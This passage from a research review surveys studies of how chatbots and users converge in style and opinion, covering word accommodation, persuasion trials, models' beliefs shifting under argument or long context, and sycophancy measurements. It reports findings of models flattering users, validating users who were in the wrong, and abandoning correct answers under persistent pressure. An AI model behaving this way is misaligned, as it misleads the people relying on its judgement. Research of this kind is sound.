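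Proper nouns are the exception. In the everyday dialogues, human replies had a proper-noun overlap of 1.5% with the previous turn. Pretrained models were close to that, but tuned models scored between 3.7% and 6.7%. In the film scripts, the human figure was 2.7% and tuned models scored between 5.6% and 10.2%. Blevins and colleagues attribute this to the difference in training. Perhaps tuning rewards replies that visibly address the request, and naming the person or place just mentioned is an easy way to do that. In the radio interviews, however, people repeated names often, and most tuned models repeated them less.

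Size made little difference. Larger models converged slightly less on most features, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Another comparison shows that the models did more than echo the last message. Blevins and colleagues compared each model's first turn with each of the five turns before it. People resemble their own earlier turns more than their partner's, so the human scores rose and fell as the comparison alternated between speakers. On most features the models' scores did the same, even though people had written all of those turns. A model that takes over one speaker's part thus picks up some of that speaker's style as well as the partner's. In a real chat, the chatbot has written the earlier turns in its role itself.

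### Two copies of one model

Scripted dialogues are short, and everyday logs are too varied for some statistical comparisons. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, created longer conversations by having a model talk to itself. They wrote 17 "language personas", which are instructions to speak in a certain way, and paired each persona with every other. This produced 136 conversations each for GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3-8B, all on the question "What makes a day a good day?"

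The researchers broke each sentence into grammatical rules, such as a verb followed by two noun phrases ("gave the policeman a toy"). For each rule that a speaker used in the second half of a conversation, they checked whether the other speaker had used it in the first half. They then repeated the check with a random speaker from another conversation. Checking only the other speaker's first half excludes repetition that comes from a model continuing its own earlier style.

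In the GPT-4o conversations, the odds that the partner had used a rule of average frequency were about 22% higher than the odds that a stranger had. The same analysis of 650 human telephone calls gave about 26%. Kandra and colleagues report two estimates for Llama, which correspond to 44% and 66%. Both are well above the human figure, but the comparison is rough because the telephone calls covered many topics and the model conversations covered only one.

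To track this over time, they generated another 520 conversations with each model between one pair of personas and compared the two speakers' grammar in successive stretches of 200 words. The difference shrank throughout, fastest at the start. This result is weaker evidence of adaptation because it lacks a comparison with strangers. Both speakers were the same model under different instructions, so if the instructions had less effect as the conversation grew, both would drift back to the model's ordinary style and become more alike without responding to each other. The first analysis guards against this, since such a drift should bring a speaker no closer to its partner than to anyone else.

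Kandra and colleagues left out twelve of the GPT-4o conversations because they ended in repeating patterns. This made sense for measuring grammar, but it removed the conversations in which the two sides had arguably become most alike.

### From style to stance

A model might adopt its user's grammar and still disagree with the user, so stance has to be measured separately. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested for changes in stance by asking models a set of questions, giving them something to do, and then asking the same questions again with the intervening text still in context. They also examined behaviour by giving the model a task in which its choice of tool implied a position. "Belief" here means only what the model answers or does.

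One set of tests paired models from different developers. In some tests, the two models debated moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests. In others, one model tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model's position shifted.

| Model | Stated belief after debate | Stated belief after persuasion | Behaviour after persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
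| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 25.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 37.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 19.4 |

The differences between models depend partly on their conversation partners. Claude often refused the risky requests. Geng and colleagues note that its refusals tended to persuade the other model that a request was harmful. Some of GPT-5's movement may therefore have been towards caution.

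A model's answers can change even when nobody argues with it. In another set of tests, models read political books and other long texts, up to 80,000 words, and then answered survey questions. Grok 4 shifted on 27.2% of the questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%, generally towards the politics of what they had read. When the models did their own web research instead, GPT-5 shifted on only 1.7%, so random variation between two askings can't explain much of its shift after reading.

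Under persuasion, the stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude changed in the early rounds and then levelled off, while their behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. A researcher who tracked only stated beliefs could wrongly conclude that the models had stopped changing.

Two other studies also found that models yield more often under longer pressure. *SPINE* (2026) had a language model play a persistent but mistaken user who adapts each challenge to the last reply. Every tested model abandoned correct positions more often in longer conversations, and this was more closely linked to emotional appeals than to other tactics. But if a model is counted as having yielded from the first time it gives way, the rate can only rise with length, so the rise alone doesn't show that models become easier to move as a conversation continues. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language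 models* (2026), wrong opinions changed the answers of all three models more often when stated over several rounds than in a single round.

### Adding a real user's history

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot conversations from 38 American students. The chatbot ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and kept each student's queries, 90 on average, in one continuous conversation. The researchers then gave five models each student's history as context and asked them for advice on ten personal conflicts.

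Jain and colleagues adapted the conflicts from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies, and its labels matched the majority of three human judges 81.5% of the time. Besides the full history, they tried a memory profile, a summary of the user that a model had extracted from the history.

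| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with full history (percentage points) | Change with memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

The profiles had the largest effect in three of the five models even though they were far shorter than the histories. But they came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may account for some of the increase. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, changed little with either profiles or histories, which suggests the effect is not inevitable.

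Some models also became more agreeable when the researchers filled the context with synthetic chats of the same length that had nothing to do with the user. Sycophancy rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. Jain suggested, in MIT LIDS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, that length may sometimes matter more than content. However, in a larger set of trials by Prasad (2026), summarised in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), length mattered much less than whether the earlier text was mostly agreement or mostly correction, and it reliably raised sycophancy only in the smaller of the six models. Llama 4 Scout is small enough to fit that pattern, but the two sets of trials used different tasks and may not have measured quite the same thing.

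Jain and colleagues also tested whether models took on their users' political views. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained policies on ten topics, with and without the student's history, and the students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own politics on a four-point scale. The history alone made no significant difference. It mattered only when the model could infer the student's views from it, in which case explanations were rated a quarter to half a point closer to those views than when the model could infer nothing. Mirroring a user's opinions therefore requires evidence of what they are, whereas approval of the user's conduct can increase even when the context holds no information about the user.

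### What makes a model move

At least three mechanisms could produce these results: copying from the context, training that rewards approval, and self-influence, where a small concession in one turn becomes the starting point for the next.

Models can match a partner's style without being trained to win approval. The pretrained models that Blevins and colleagues tested had no such training, yet they generally matched their partners more closely than the tuned models did. Blevins and colleagues think the cause is pretraining itself, which uses complete documents, often by a single author, and so rewards text that is consistent with what came before.

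Training seems to affect stance differently from style. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) cites an earlier finding that tuning makes models more sycophantic over several turns, while greater size makes them less so. The same kind of training may make a model less likely to echo a user's style but more likely to agree with the user. If so, a chatbot with a low style matching score may still change its position when a user argues with it.

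In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tried to distinguish copying from pleasing the user in four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. They chose factual questions that the models answered correctly, added a claim supporting a wrong answer, and varied the claim's stated source. Claims from apparently credible sources changed the answers far more often than the user's claims did, although the user's claims should have had the most effect if the models were mainly pleasing the user. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. The user still had some special influence, since an unsupported claim was more effective coming from the user than from a neutral third party.

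Shapira and colleagues also told the models in some prompts that the user would see their answer, and in others that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases, which counts against the idea that the models agree to win the reader's approval. Approval training could still be the origin of the behaviour, because a habit learned in training could persist whoever is reading. The researchers also told the models in both conditions that only factual correctness would affect their score, which may have reduced any difference between the audiences.

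Their comparison of models shows why a low rate of sycophancy can be misleading. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 78%. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of the credible source's suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 was harder to mislead than Sonnet 5 but also harder to correct.

Shapira and colleagues looked for a shared cause inside two small open models. They found 1,000 weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) that supported agreement with users' false claims, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, while their general performance barely changed. This is good evidence that factual sycophancy shares some mechanisms with ordinary learning from context. This finding may not apply to the excessive validation that Jain and colleagues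 measured, because Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that the same weights supported flattery or moral validation.

Editing the model's side of a conversation can show how its earlier replies influence later ones. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replayed real chats with the model's earlier replies removed or shortened. When the full replies stayed in context, models sometimes carried over errors and stylistic quirks. In one chat, a user switched from one method of plotting data to another, and the model introduced a bug by carrying a setting from the old method into the new code. It didn't make this mistake when its previous reply was removed. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary made new replies about 25% shorter, partly because the models repeated themselves less.

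*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect more systematically in five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The models had worked on tasks whose details a simulated user revealed over several turns. The researchers replayed the same user messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged." This raised the final score by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller sample, the gain was 0.069 with this short replacement and 0.068 with a replacement as long as the original, so the shorter context did not cause the improvement. When the researchers replaced one reply at a time in conversations that had gone badly, most replacements changed nothing, but 63.7% of the conversations had at least one reply whose removal helped.

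A model's earlier text influences its later text, but unevenly. Li and colleagues measured success at tasks, but the same replay could be scored for style or stance. If a chatbot gradually came to agree that a user's neighbours were hostile, a researcher could keep the user's messages, replace the chatbot's statements about the neighbours with neutral ones, and see how much of the agreement remained. Prasad found that earlier agreement matters more than length, which suggests that some of the agreement would disappear. Self-influence could also help the user, since a chatbot that disagreed clearly at the start would have its own disagreement in context.

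### When the partner can't respond

No live user responds to the model's output in any of these tests. In Blevins and colleagues' design, the florist's customer has a fixed script, so even if the model asks about delivery, the customer's later lines still follow from the offer of baby's breath. Jain and colleagues used real histories, but the students never continued their conversations with the models under test. Li and colleagues state that their estimates exclude any effect that passes through a change in the user's behaviour. The conversation partners in Kandra and Geng's tests do respond, but they are language models too, and the simulated user in *SPINE* has instructions to keep disagreeing.

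These designs give a clean estimate of how a model responds to given messages, which is half of a mutual process. They can't show what messages the model would have received from a person reacting to its replies. A user who gets an enthusiastic reply might make a bolder claim next, which would put more pressure on the model than a fixed script would. Another user might feel satisfied and change the subject, or notice the flattery and begin to distrust the model.

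## Experiments on how far people move toward chatbots

Researchers have run experiments with live participants to test whether chatbots change people's language, how they describe themselves, or their opinions. The experiments on language and self-description are small, with between 20 and about 90 participants each, while the largest opinion trials have thousands.

### Agreeing on a word

In *Human Alignment*, Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues (2025) had 20 people play a cooperative word game. In each round, both partners write a word without seeing the other's, and then both words appear. The aim is to write the same word as soon as possible without reusing any earlier one. In one game, a player opened with "sunshine" and GPT-4o with "cellar", and both wrote "door" in the seventh round.

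Each player played 16 games, half against another person and half against GPT-4o. In half the games of each kind, the researchers told players the wrong partner type, so players sometimes thought a person was an AI or the model was a person. This separates the effect of the partner's behavior from the effect of what the player believes the partner is.

Games between two people took 6.4 rounds on average, and games with GPT-4o took 8.4. Players were about equally likely to agree within the 16-round limit with either partner. To find out why games with the model were slower, Cazalets and colleagues used a database of word associations to score how closely each new word was related to the words of the previous round. Players chose words less closely related to their partner's last word when the partner was GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that players noticed the model adapting to them more than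 a person would, and so left the adapting to it.

Two of their other results fit this explanation poorly. If players had stayed where they were, they should have chosen words closer to their own last word, but the scores did not differ significantly. Players also didn't describe the model's strategy differently from a person's in questionnaires after each game. GPT-4o may instead associate words differently from people, which would make its words harder to build on. Cazalets and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the slower convergence.

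How the partner was described made no measurable difference to any of this. However, the abstract of the ICLR conference version of *Human Alignment* reports that players' beliefs did modify the effects. With only 20 players, the experiment could easily miss a moderate effect of belief. The main tests also treat each game as independent, although every player played several, so the differences are less certain than their p-values indicate.

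If the researchers are right about the cause, adaptation on one side can reduce adaptation on the other. A user might adapt little to a chatbot because the chatbot adapts so much to the user. The user's low score would then be a result of the interaction, and would not show that the chatbot has no effect on the user.

### What people expect of a chatbot

According to Chen and colleagues, earlier experiments by Branigan and colleagues found that people reused an older computer's grammar more than another person's. Branigan and colleagues thought people expected the computer to understand less and adjusted to help it. If so, people should adapt less to a fluent chatbot than they did to older computers. Blevins found that users adapt to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to each other. She suggests that once a program writes coherently, people respond to its language as they would to anyone's.

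Contrary to this account, telling players that their partner was an AI didn't make them adapt more in the word game. Perhaps people who use ChatGPT no longer assume that an AI partner needs help.

Expectations seem to affect how people write at the start of a conversation. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared the opening messages that customers sent to human agents and to chatbots. A language model scored each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness, 5.3% higher for grammar and 1.4% higher for variety of vocabulary. The two sets did not differ significantly in how informative, clear or emotional they were. As an extreme example of the plainer style, Zhang and Yu had a model rewrite a request for help with a trip as "paris next month. flights hotels?"

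These customers were not randomly assigned, so those who reached a chatbot may have differed from the others or had simpler problems. But Zhang and Yu also cite an earlier study of chat services that combined humans and bots. Users who knew a human was involved wrote longer messages and more complex sentences, with more function words relative to content words. Since style matching scores are based on function words, a user's belief about the partner could change the score before the partner has written anything.

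Users adopt this plainer register to suit an imagined partner, as the low-status speakers did in Thakerar's study. It also moves them away from the style of most chatbots, which write politely and in full sentences. A user who starts out curt and gradually relaxes into ordinary prose will therefore move closer to the chatbot's style without having picked up anything from it.

*Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) describes a possible case of this in chat logs. Users thanked the chatbot more often in their second message than in their first, and more often still by their fourth. The paper attributes this to users starting as if they were typing into a search engine and later writing as they would to a person. But since most thanks came in the last message of a conversation, the increase may only show that conversations were ending.

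### Writing a story together

In the word game, each move is a single word. In *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing*, Fundal and Bizzoni (2026) studied a freer exchange in which 87 people each wrote a story with one of four language models. The person and the model took turns for ten rounds, adding about 25 to 30 words at a time.

Fundal and Bizzoni gave every turn a valence score, using an embedding to place it on a line between negative and positive words. When a user's turn was one unit more positive, the model's next turn was 0.232 units more positive on average. When a model's turn was one unit more positive, the user's next turn was only 0.091 units more positive on average. They also counted how often each speaker's valence moved in the same direction as the other's. Models did this in 58.9% of turns, while users did it in 49.2%, about the rate expected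 by chance.

Users' turns were also closer in meaning to their own previous turn than to the model's, even though the model's was more recent. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, at 0.012 on the cosine scale. The models' turns were not significantly closer to either side's previous turn.

Even the slope of 0.091 may overstate how much the mood of the models' writing affected users. Suppose a user is writing a sad story, the model continues it in the same mood, and the user then writes another sad turn that they would have written anyway. Fundal and Bizzoni's regression can't account for this because it doesn't include the user's own previous turn, as a Granger test does. They also had no pairs of human writers, so it is unclear whether users would have followed a human co-author any more closely.

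Fundal and Bizzoni conclude that users did more than the models to drive the plot, partly because users' turns were harder to predict from the story so far. However, they measured predictability with a language model, which may predict machine-written prose more easily than human prose. Three of the four co-writing models had a more positive average tone than the average user, while Claude's was more negative, so any drift in mood might depend on which model a person uses.

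### Describing oneself

A chatbot might also change how people see their own personalities. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) asked 92 people in the United States to rate themselves on 20 personality traits, chat with GPT-4o, and then rate themselves again. Half chose from a list of personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, and the other half from a list of impersonal ones, such as why cats are popular on the internet. The conversations averaged 21 turns and nine minutes.

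To profile the chatbot, the researchers had GPT-4o complete the same questionnaire 100 times and averaged its answers. They then added up the gaps between each person and the chatbot on all 20 traits. For people who discussed personal topics, the total fell from 4.19 to 3.83, so the average gap per trait shrank from about 21 percentage points to 19. For people who discussed impersonal topics, the total fell from 4.55 to 4.38, which was not significant. The difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.026).

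Most people were unaware of any change. In the personal group, 33 of 46 said their view of themselves had stayed the same. The chatbot probably did not change their ratings by telling them what they were like, because only 13 of the 1,919 turns mentioned any of the traits.

People who talked for longer tended to move closer to the chatbot's profile, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.245), so conversation length accounts for about 6% of the variation between people. Participants could stop when they liked after five minutes and ten turns, so those who were enjoying themselves may have both stayed longer and changed more. People whose ratings moved further towards the chatbot's did report more enjoyment.

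A more serious weakness of the experiment is that everyone talked to the same default version of GPT-4o. If that version rates itself highly on pleasant traits, anyone who felt better about themselves after a friendly chat about their own life would rate themselves more like the chatbot, even if its personality had not influenced them. This could also explain why participants' self-ratings became more alike. To rule out this explanation, researchers would need to give people chatbots with different personalities and see whether those who talk to a gloomy one rate themselves as gloomier afterwards.

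Li and colleagues measured convergence by the change in distance, the method that Sanker and Cohen Priva criticise. In this study, the amount of change did not depend significantly on how far apart the person and chatbot started, so the problem with the method seems less severe than it was for speech.

### Learning from bare answers

People can also adopt a judgement without being given a reason for it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

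Glickman and Sharot trained an image classifier on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. The human answers were inconsistent, so the classifier could improve its predictions by favoring the more common one. When they trained the same kind of classifier on accurate answers with the same slight lean toward "more sad", it did not exaggerate the lean.

A new group of 50 people then judged faces, first alone and then with the classifier. For each of 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. Their rate of "more sad" answers rose from 49.9% alone to 56.3% with the classifier, and reached 61.4% in the last block of trials. These figures count only the answers people gave before seeing the classifier's, so people had learned the bias and were not just copying. When the researchers replaced the classifier with other people, the rate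 rose only from 50.6% to 51.5%.

Participants' beliefs about the source also mattered. When they thought the classifier's answers came from a person, the rate reached only 55.3% in the last block. When they thought other people's answers came from an AI, it reached 54.6%. Belief may matter most when it gives people a reason to defer. People may well expect an AI to be better at averaging faces, but players in the word game had no particular reason to think one would be better at choosing words.

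People can learn from an accurate partner in the same way. In another task, participants estimated the percentage of dots moving to the right. An algorithm that was always correct reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, while a biased algorithm increased their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were about equally strong. Users' own reports of how much a chatbot has influenced them are therefore unlikely to be reliable.

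The first group of people biased the classifier, which then biased the last group. Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but they did not close the loop by retraining the classifier on the last group's answers. A chatbot closes it within one conversation, because each new user message becomes part of its input. These experiments can't show what happens in that case. They also involved no conversation and did not test whether the bias lasted.

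### Measuring a change of opinion

To measure convergence in opinion, a researcher needs to know both parties' stances before and after the conversation. Users can rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, preferably on a form outside the chat. To get the model's stance, the researcher can copy the conversation at a given point, ask the copy the same question several times and average the answers. These questions can't influence the real conversation because the user never sees them.

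Three invented cases show why both sides matter.

| | User's stance | Chatbot's stance | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot persuades the user | 40 → 60 | 70 → 70 | 30 → 10 |
| The chatbot gives way | 40 → 40 | 70 → 50 | 30 → 10 |
| Both go further | 60 → 85 | 65 → 90 | 5 → 5 |

The gap alone doesn't distinguish the top two rows or show the 25-point moves in the bottom row. Researchers therefore also need to report how far each party moved and in which direction.

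These experiments also need a control group, because people's ratings can change for reasons other than the chatbot's arguments. In some trials, the control group chats with an AI about a neutral topic. This controls for the passing of time and any general effect of talking to a chatbot, but not for the effect of thinking harder about the issue. Other researchers ask the control group to record their own views on the issue without a chatbot, which controls for the effect of thinking about the issue but not for that of talking to a chatbot. A trial with both control groups could separate the two effects.

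### What persuasion trials have found

The largest set of trials is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Three of its experiments measured attitudes to British policy issues, in 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people. Participants rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, discussed it in text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations had a median length of six turns and 14 minutes. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

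The AI systems moved people about 13 points more than the neutral chat did. Elite competitive debaters, who had cash incentives and about eight hours of paid preparation, managed 8.3 points. Of the people who initially opposed a stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 who rated their attitudes again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9, or about 14% of the original. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

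*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) gives an intermediate point. Its conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, and 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The two sets of trials used different models, so their results can't be plotted as a single curve, but in both, more than half of the effect disappeared.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compared how far a persuasive chatbot and a neutral one shifted people's moral judgements. The difference between the two on the paper's index of persuasion hardly grew, from 0.107 right after the conversation to 0.128 two weeks later. The persuasive chatbot's scores alone suggest a shift that grew more, from 0.087 to 0.158, but the neutral chatbot's scores also rose, from −0.020 to 0.030. The trial had only about 50 participants, and the two-week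 difference was barely significant (p = 0.043).

A change in stated opinion is also a poor guide to what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than 10 percentage points, but that the effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated across the different versions of the AI. Geng and colleagues saw something similar in models, whose behaviour kept changing after their stated beliefs had levelled off.

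In all these trials, the AI had instructions to persuade, which everyday chatbots normally lack. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary use in *The AI's Poker Face*. They asked 616 people whether feminism had gone too far, on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). About three-quarters then discussed the topic aloud with GPT-4o, for about 16 turns and ten minutes on average. The rest recorded their own views.

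Some participants talked to a version instructed to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, and their ratings moved 0.96 points in that direction compared with the control group. A version that maintained the opposite moved people 0.38 points the other way. The third version had no instructions to take a side, but still moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough", which Frantzi and colleagues think was GPT-4o's own leaning. This is the best evidence here that ordinary conversation can draw people towards a model's views without anyone intending it, though it concerns one question and one model, which is now retired.

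### Argument or drift toward the partner

A user might move toward a chatbot's opinion because the chatbot gave good reasons, or because the user trusts it, likes it or wants to get along with it. The difference matters for runaway convergence because a user can check reasons against something outside the conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues have the best evidence that argument matters. In one condition, they made the AI write like a human debater, using about 55 words per message instead of 294 and waiting a minute and a half before each reply. The AI's effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of debaters who had received extra coaching. The AI also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

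Participants rated the slower AI's arguments, and how much they had learned from it, about 12 points lower. Rapport fell less, with ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well they felt understood dropping by between 6 and 7 points. This suggests that the flow of information accounted for most of the effect, though the condition changed both information flow and rapport at once.

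A chatbot that persuades people by making many claims may also not be giving them good reasons. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants mostly could not tell which were which.

Frantzi and colleagues examined whether agreeable behaviour makes a chatbot more persuasive. A second language model judged whether GPT-4o had been sycophantic in each conversation, meaning that it had flattered the user or softened its disagreement so much that it no longer really challenged them. Sycophancy was associated with how much users liked the conversation and how much they felt the AI agreed with them, but not with how much their opinions changed.

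This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because GPT-4o was sycophantic in 87% to 98% of conversations, depending on the condition, which left few others for comparison. The estimated effect on opinion was −0.05 points, with a margin of error of about half a point either way, so the data are also compatible with an effect as large as the 0.37-point shift that GPT-4o produced without instructions. The results do show that a user can feel agreed with while moving towards the chatbot's position, so asking users whether the chatbot shared their views is a poor way to find out who moved.

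Other experiments show that people can move without being given reasons. Glickman and Sharot's classifier gave only its answers. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants and a second AI agent were both targets of persuasion in the same conversation. Participants rated their own acceptance at each of five turns, and it rose more sharply when the second agent gave in. The researchers attribute this to conformity. The repeated ratings let them see when people moved, which a single final rating would have hidden.

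A direct test would vary the reasons and the partner separately. Some participants could read the chatbot's arguments as a plain document, while others talk to a chatbot that states its position without giving reasons. A third group could talk to a chatbot that also mentions an unrelated opinion in passing. For example, it might argue at length for a congestion charge and remark that it also favours a later start to the school day. If users move towards it on the congestion charge, the cause could be argument or drift, but argument can't explain a move towards its view on school hours because it gave no reasons for that view. A comparison group would talk to a chatbot that makes the same case for the congestion charge but remarks that it prefers an early start.

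### Who measured both sides

Fundal and Bizzoni applied the same measures to both parties in a live exchange and compared the results. Cazalets and colleagues recorded every word from both players, but their conclusions are mainly about the human players. Li and colleagues measured GPT-4o's personality outside the conversations, so they could not see whether it presented itself differently to different people. Glickman and Sharot used a classifier that could not change in response to participants.

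In one of the opinion trials, Frantzi and colleagues also compared the language, but not the stances, of users and GPT-4o. They used embeddings to measure how far each turn was from the opening of the conversation and from everything the user said. Users moved further from the opening than GPT-4o did. When GPT-4o was defending the view that feminism had gone too far, its language moved closer to users' language late in the conversation. Frantzi and colleagues treat this as exploratory, and the estimates for the later turns are very uncertain. The shift may also mean only that GPT-4o had taken up the users' subjects.

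None of these trials measured the model's stance before and after the conversation. Their designs treat the chatbot as a fixed source of influence, but Geng and colleagues found that models' stated positions can shift a good deal under persuasion. If a user and a chatbot had both become more extreme, as in the bottom row of the table, these trials would have recorded only the user's change.

### Minutes of conversation

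The conversations in these experiments mostly lasted between nine and 14 minutes. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) is an exception. It reports a randomised trial of daily use, but its published outcomes are things like loneliness and dependence, not style or opinion.

A short trial could overstate the effects of longer use. The participants were mostly unfamiliar with the topic's practical consequences, had nothing to lose by changing a rating, and went back to friends, news and habits that supported their old opinion. These conditions may partly explain the decline from 12.9 points to 1.9.

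But short trials could also miss most of the effect. Someone who discusses the same worry with a chatbot every evening is influenced again before the earlier effect has faded. If every conversation caused a lasting shift of 1.9 points, ten would cause a shift of 19. More plausibly, each would add less than the one before, as the user has less room left to move or has already heard all the arguments. Li and colleagues think that shifts in self-description could accumulate, because studies of human conversation have found that they do, but they describe the changes they measured as short-term.

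Participants in these trials also had little control over the topic. Users at home choose their own, often because it already matters a great deal to them, and can keep returning to a chatbot that agrees. To test whether the effects accumulate, researchers could randomly assign people to discuss a question of their choice with a chatbot either once or every day for a month, and measure both the person's and the chatbot's stance each week.

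## What logs of everyday chatbot use show about style

Logs of ordinary use record people talking for their own reasons, whereas people in experiments usually discuss a topic that a researcher has chosen. The logs contain every word from both sides, so researchers can apply the same measure to the user and the chatbot. However, they don't record what users privately think, and the users weren't randomly assigned to a chatbot.

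Much of this work relies on WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to share their chats. Blevins used it, as did Chen and colleagues, and both found that the chatbot adapted more than its users did. They disagree about whether users' style keeps moving towards the chatbot's as a conversation goes on.

### How strongly each side responds

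Blevins analyzed up to 5,000 conversations with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in each of eight languages. Each conversation had 2 to 10 turn pairs. She calculated coordination scores for nine categories of function word and for the 100 most frequent nouns that passed her filter in each language. For comparison, she did the same with two collections of English conversations between people, one of everyday dialogues (DailyDialog) and one from a chat room where people helped each other with the Ubuntu operating system.

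| English conversations | Function words (average) | Negations | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT responding to users | 0.068 | 0.213 | 0.442 |
| Users responding to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.081 | 0.141 |
| DailyDialog speakers | 0.036 | −0.005 | 0.132 |
| Ubuntu users asking for help | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.104 |
| Ubuntu users giving help | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.103 |

The figure of 0.035 means that users were on average 3.5 percentage points more likely than usual to use a category of word when ChatGPT had just used it. This is close to the figure for conversations between people, and Blevins concludes that users accommodate ChatGPT much as they would another person. The exception is negation. ChatGPT and its users responded quite strongly to each other's negations, whereas people talking to each other hardly did.

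The gap between ChatGPT and its users is harder to interpret, because the score is biased towards whichever side uses a word more often. If ChatGPT's longer messages contained a typical noun three times as often as users' messages did, that difference could produce nearly all of the gap for nouns.

The same bias lowers users' scores relative to those from human conversations, because ChatGPT's long messages contain most words more often than a person's short ones do. So users may respond to ChatGPT somewhat more than the similar scores suggest. But Blevins doesn't control for message length, which explained most of the apparent coordination in the court hearings that Gao and colleagues reanalysed.

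Long replies also limit scores on very common words, because almost any reply of several hundred words contains a preposition, whatever the user wrote. ChatGPT scored only 0.022 on prepositions, barely above its users' 0.018. A long reply may well contain no negation, so the user's message can have more effect on whether one appears.

ChatGPT scored higher than its users in all eight languages. Its average for function words ranged from 0.048 in Portuguese to 0.135 in Italian, while users' averages ranged from 0.016 in Chinese to 0.052 in Italian. Some of this variation comes from the dictionaries. The Italian dictionary covers only five of the nine categories, and ChatGPT scored 0.337 on one of them, quantifiers. Without quantifiers, its Italian average falls to 0.085, similar to the French and Turkish averages. ChatGPT's higher score in every language is more informative than the ranking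 of the languages, although a chatbot that writes longer messages in every language would tend to produce the same pattern.

Blevins also tested whether scores changed with each turn. She ran 32 regressions, one for each combination of language, speaker and type of word, and found a significant trend in ten. Chance alone would produce one or two, so some are probably real, but four go up and six go down. In Russian, users and ChatGPT responded more to each other's function words as conversations continued, while in Portuguese both responded less. In English, the only significant trend was a rise in ChatGPT's score for nouns.

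### The first reply and the turns after it

In 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, Chen and colleagues compared each message with the partner's previous message and with a stranger's. Over the ten positions they analysed, the chatbot's messages were on average 0.068 more similar to its own user's messages than to strangers', on a cosine scale from 0 to 1. For users, the difference was 0.037.

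Chen and colleagues describe the chatbot's adaptation as front-loaded and the users' as gradual. The chatbot's first reply was 0.171 more similar to its own user's message than to a stranger's, and after that the difference settled at about 0.068. The users' difference started lower and grew by about 0.004 per turn.

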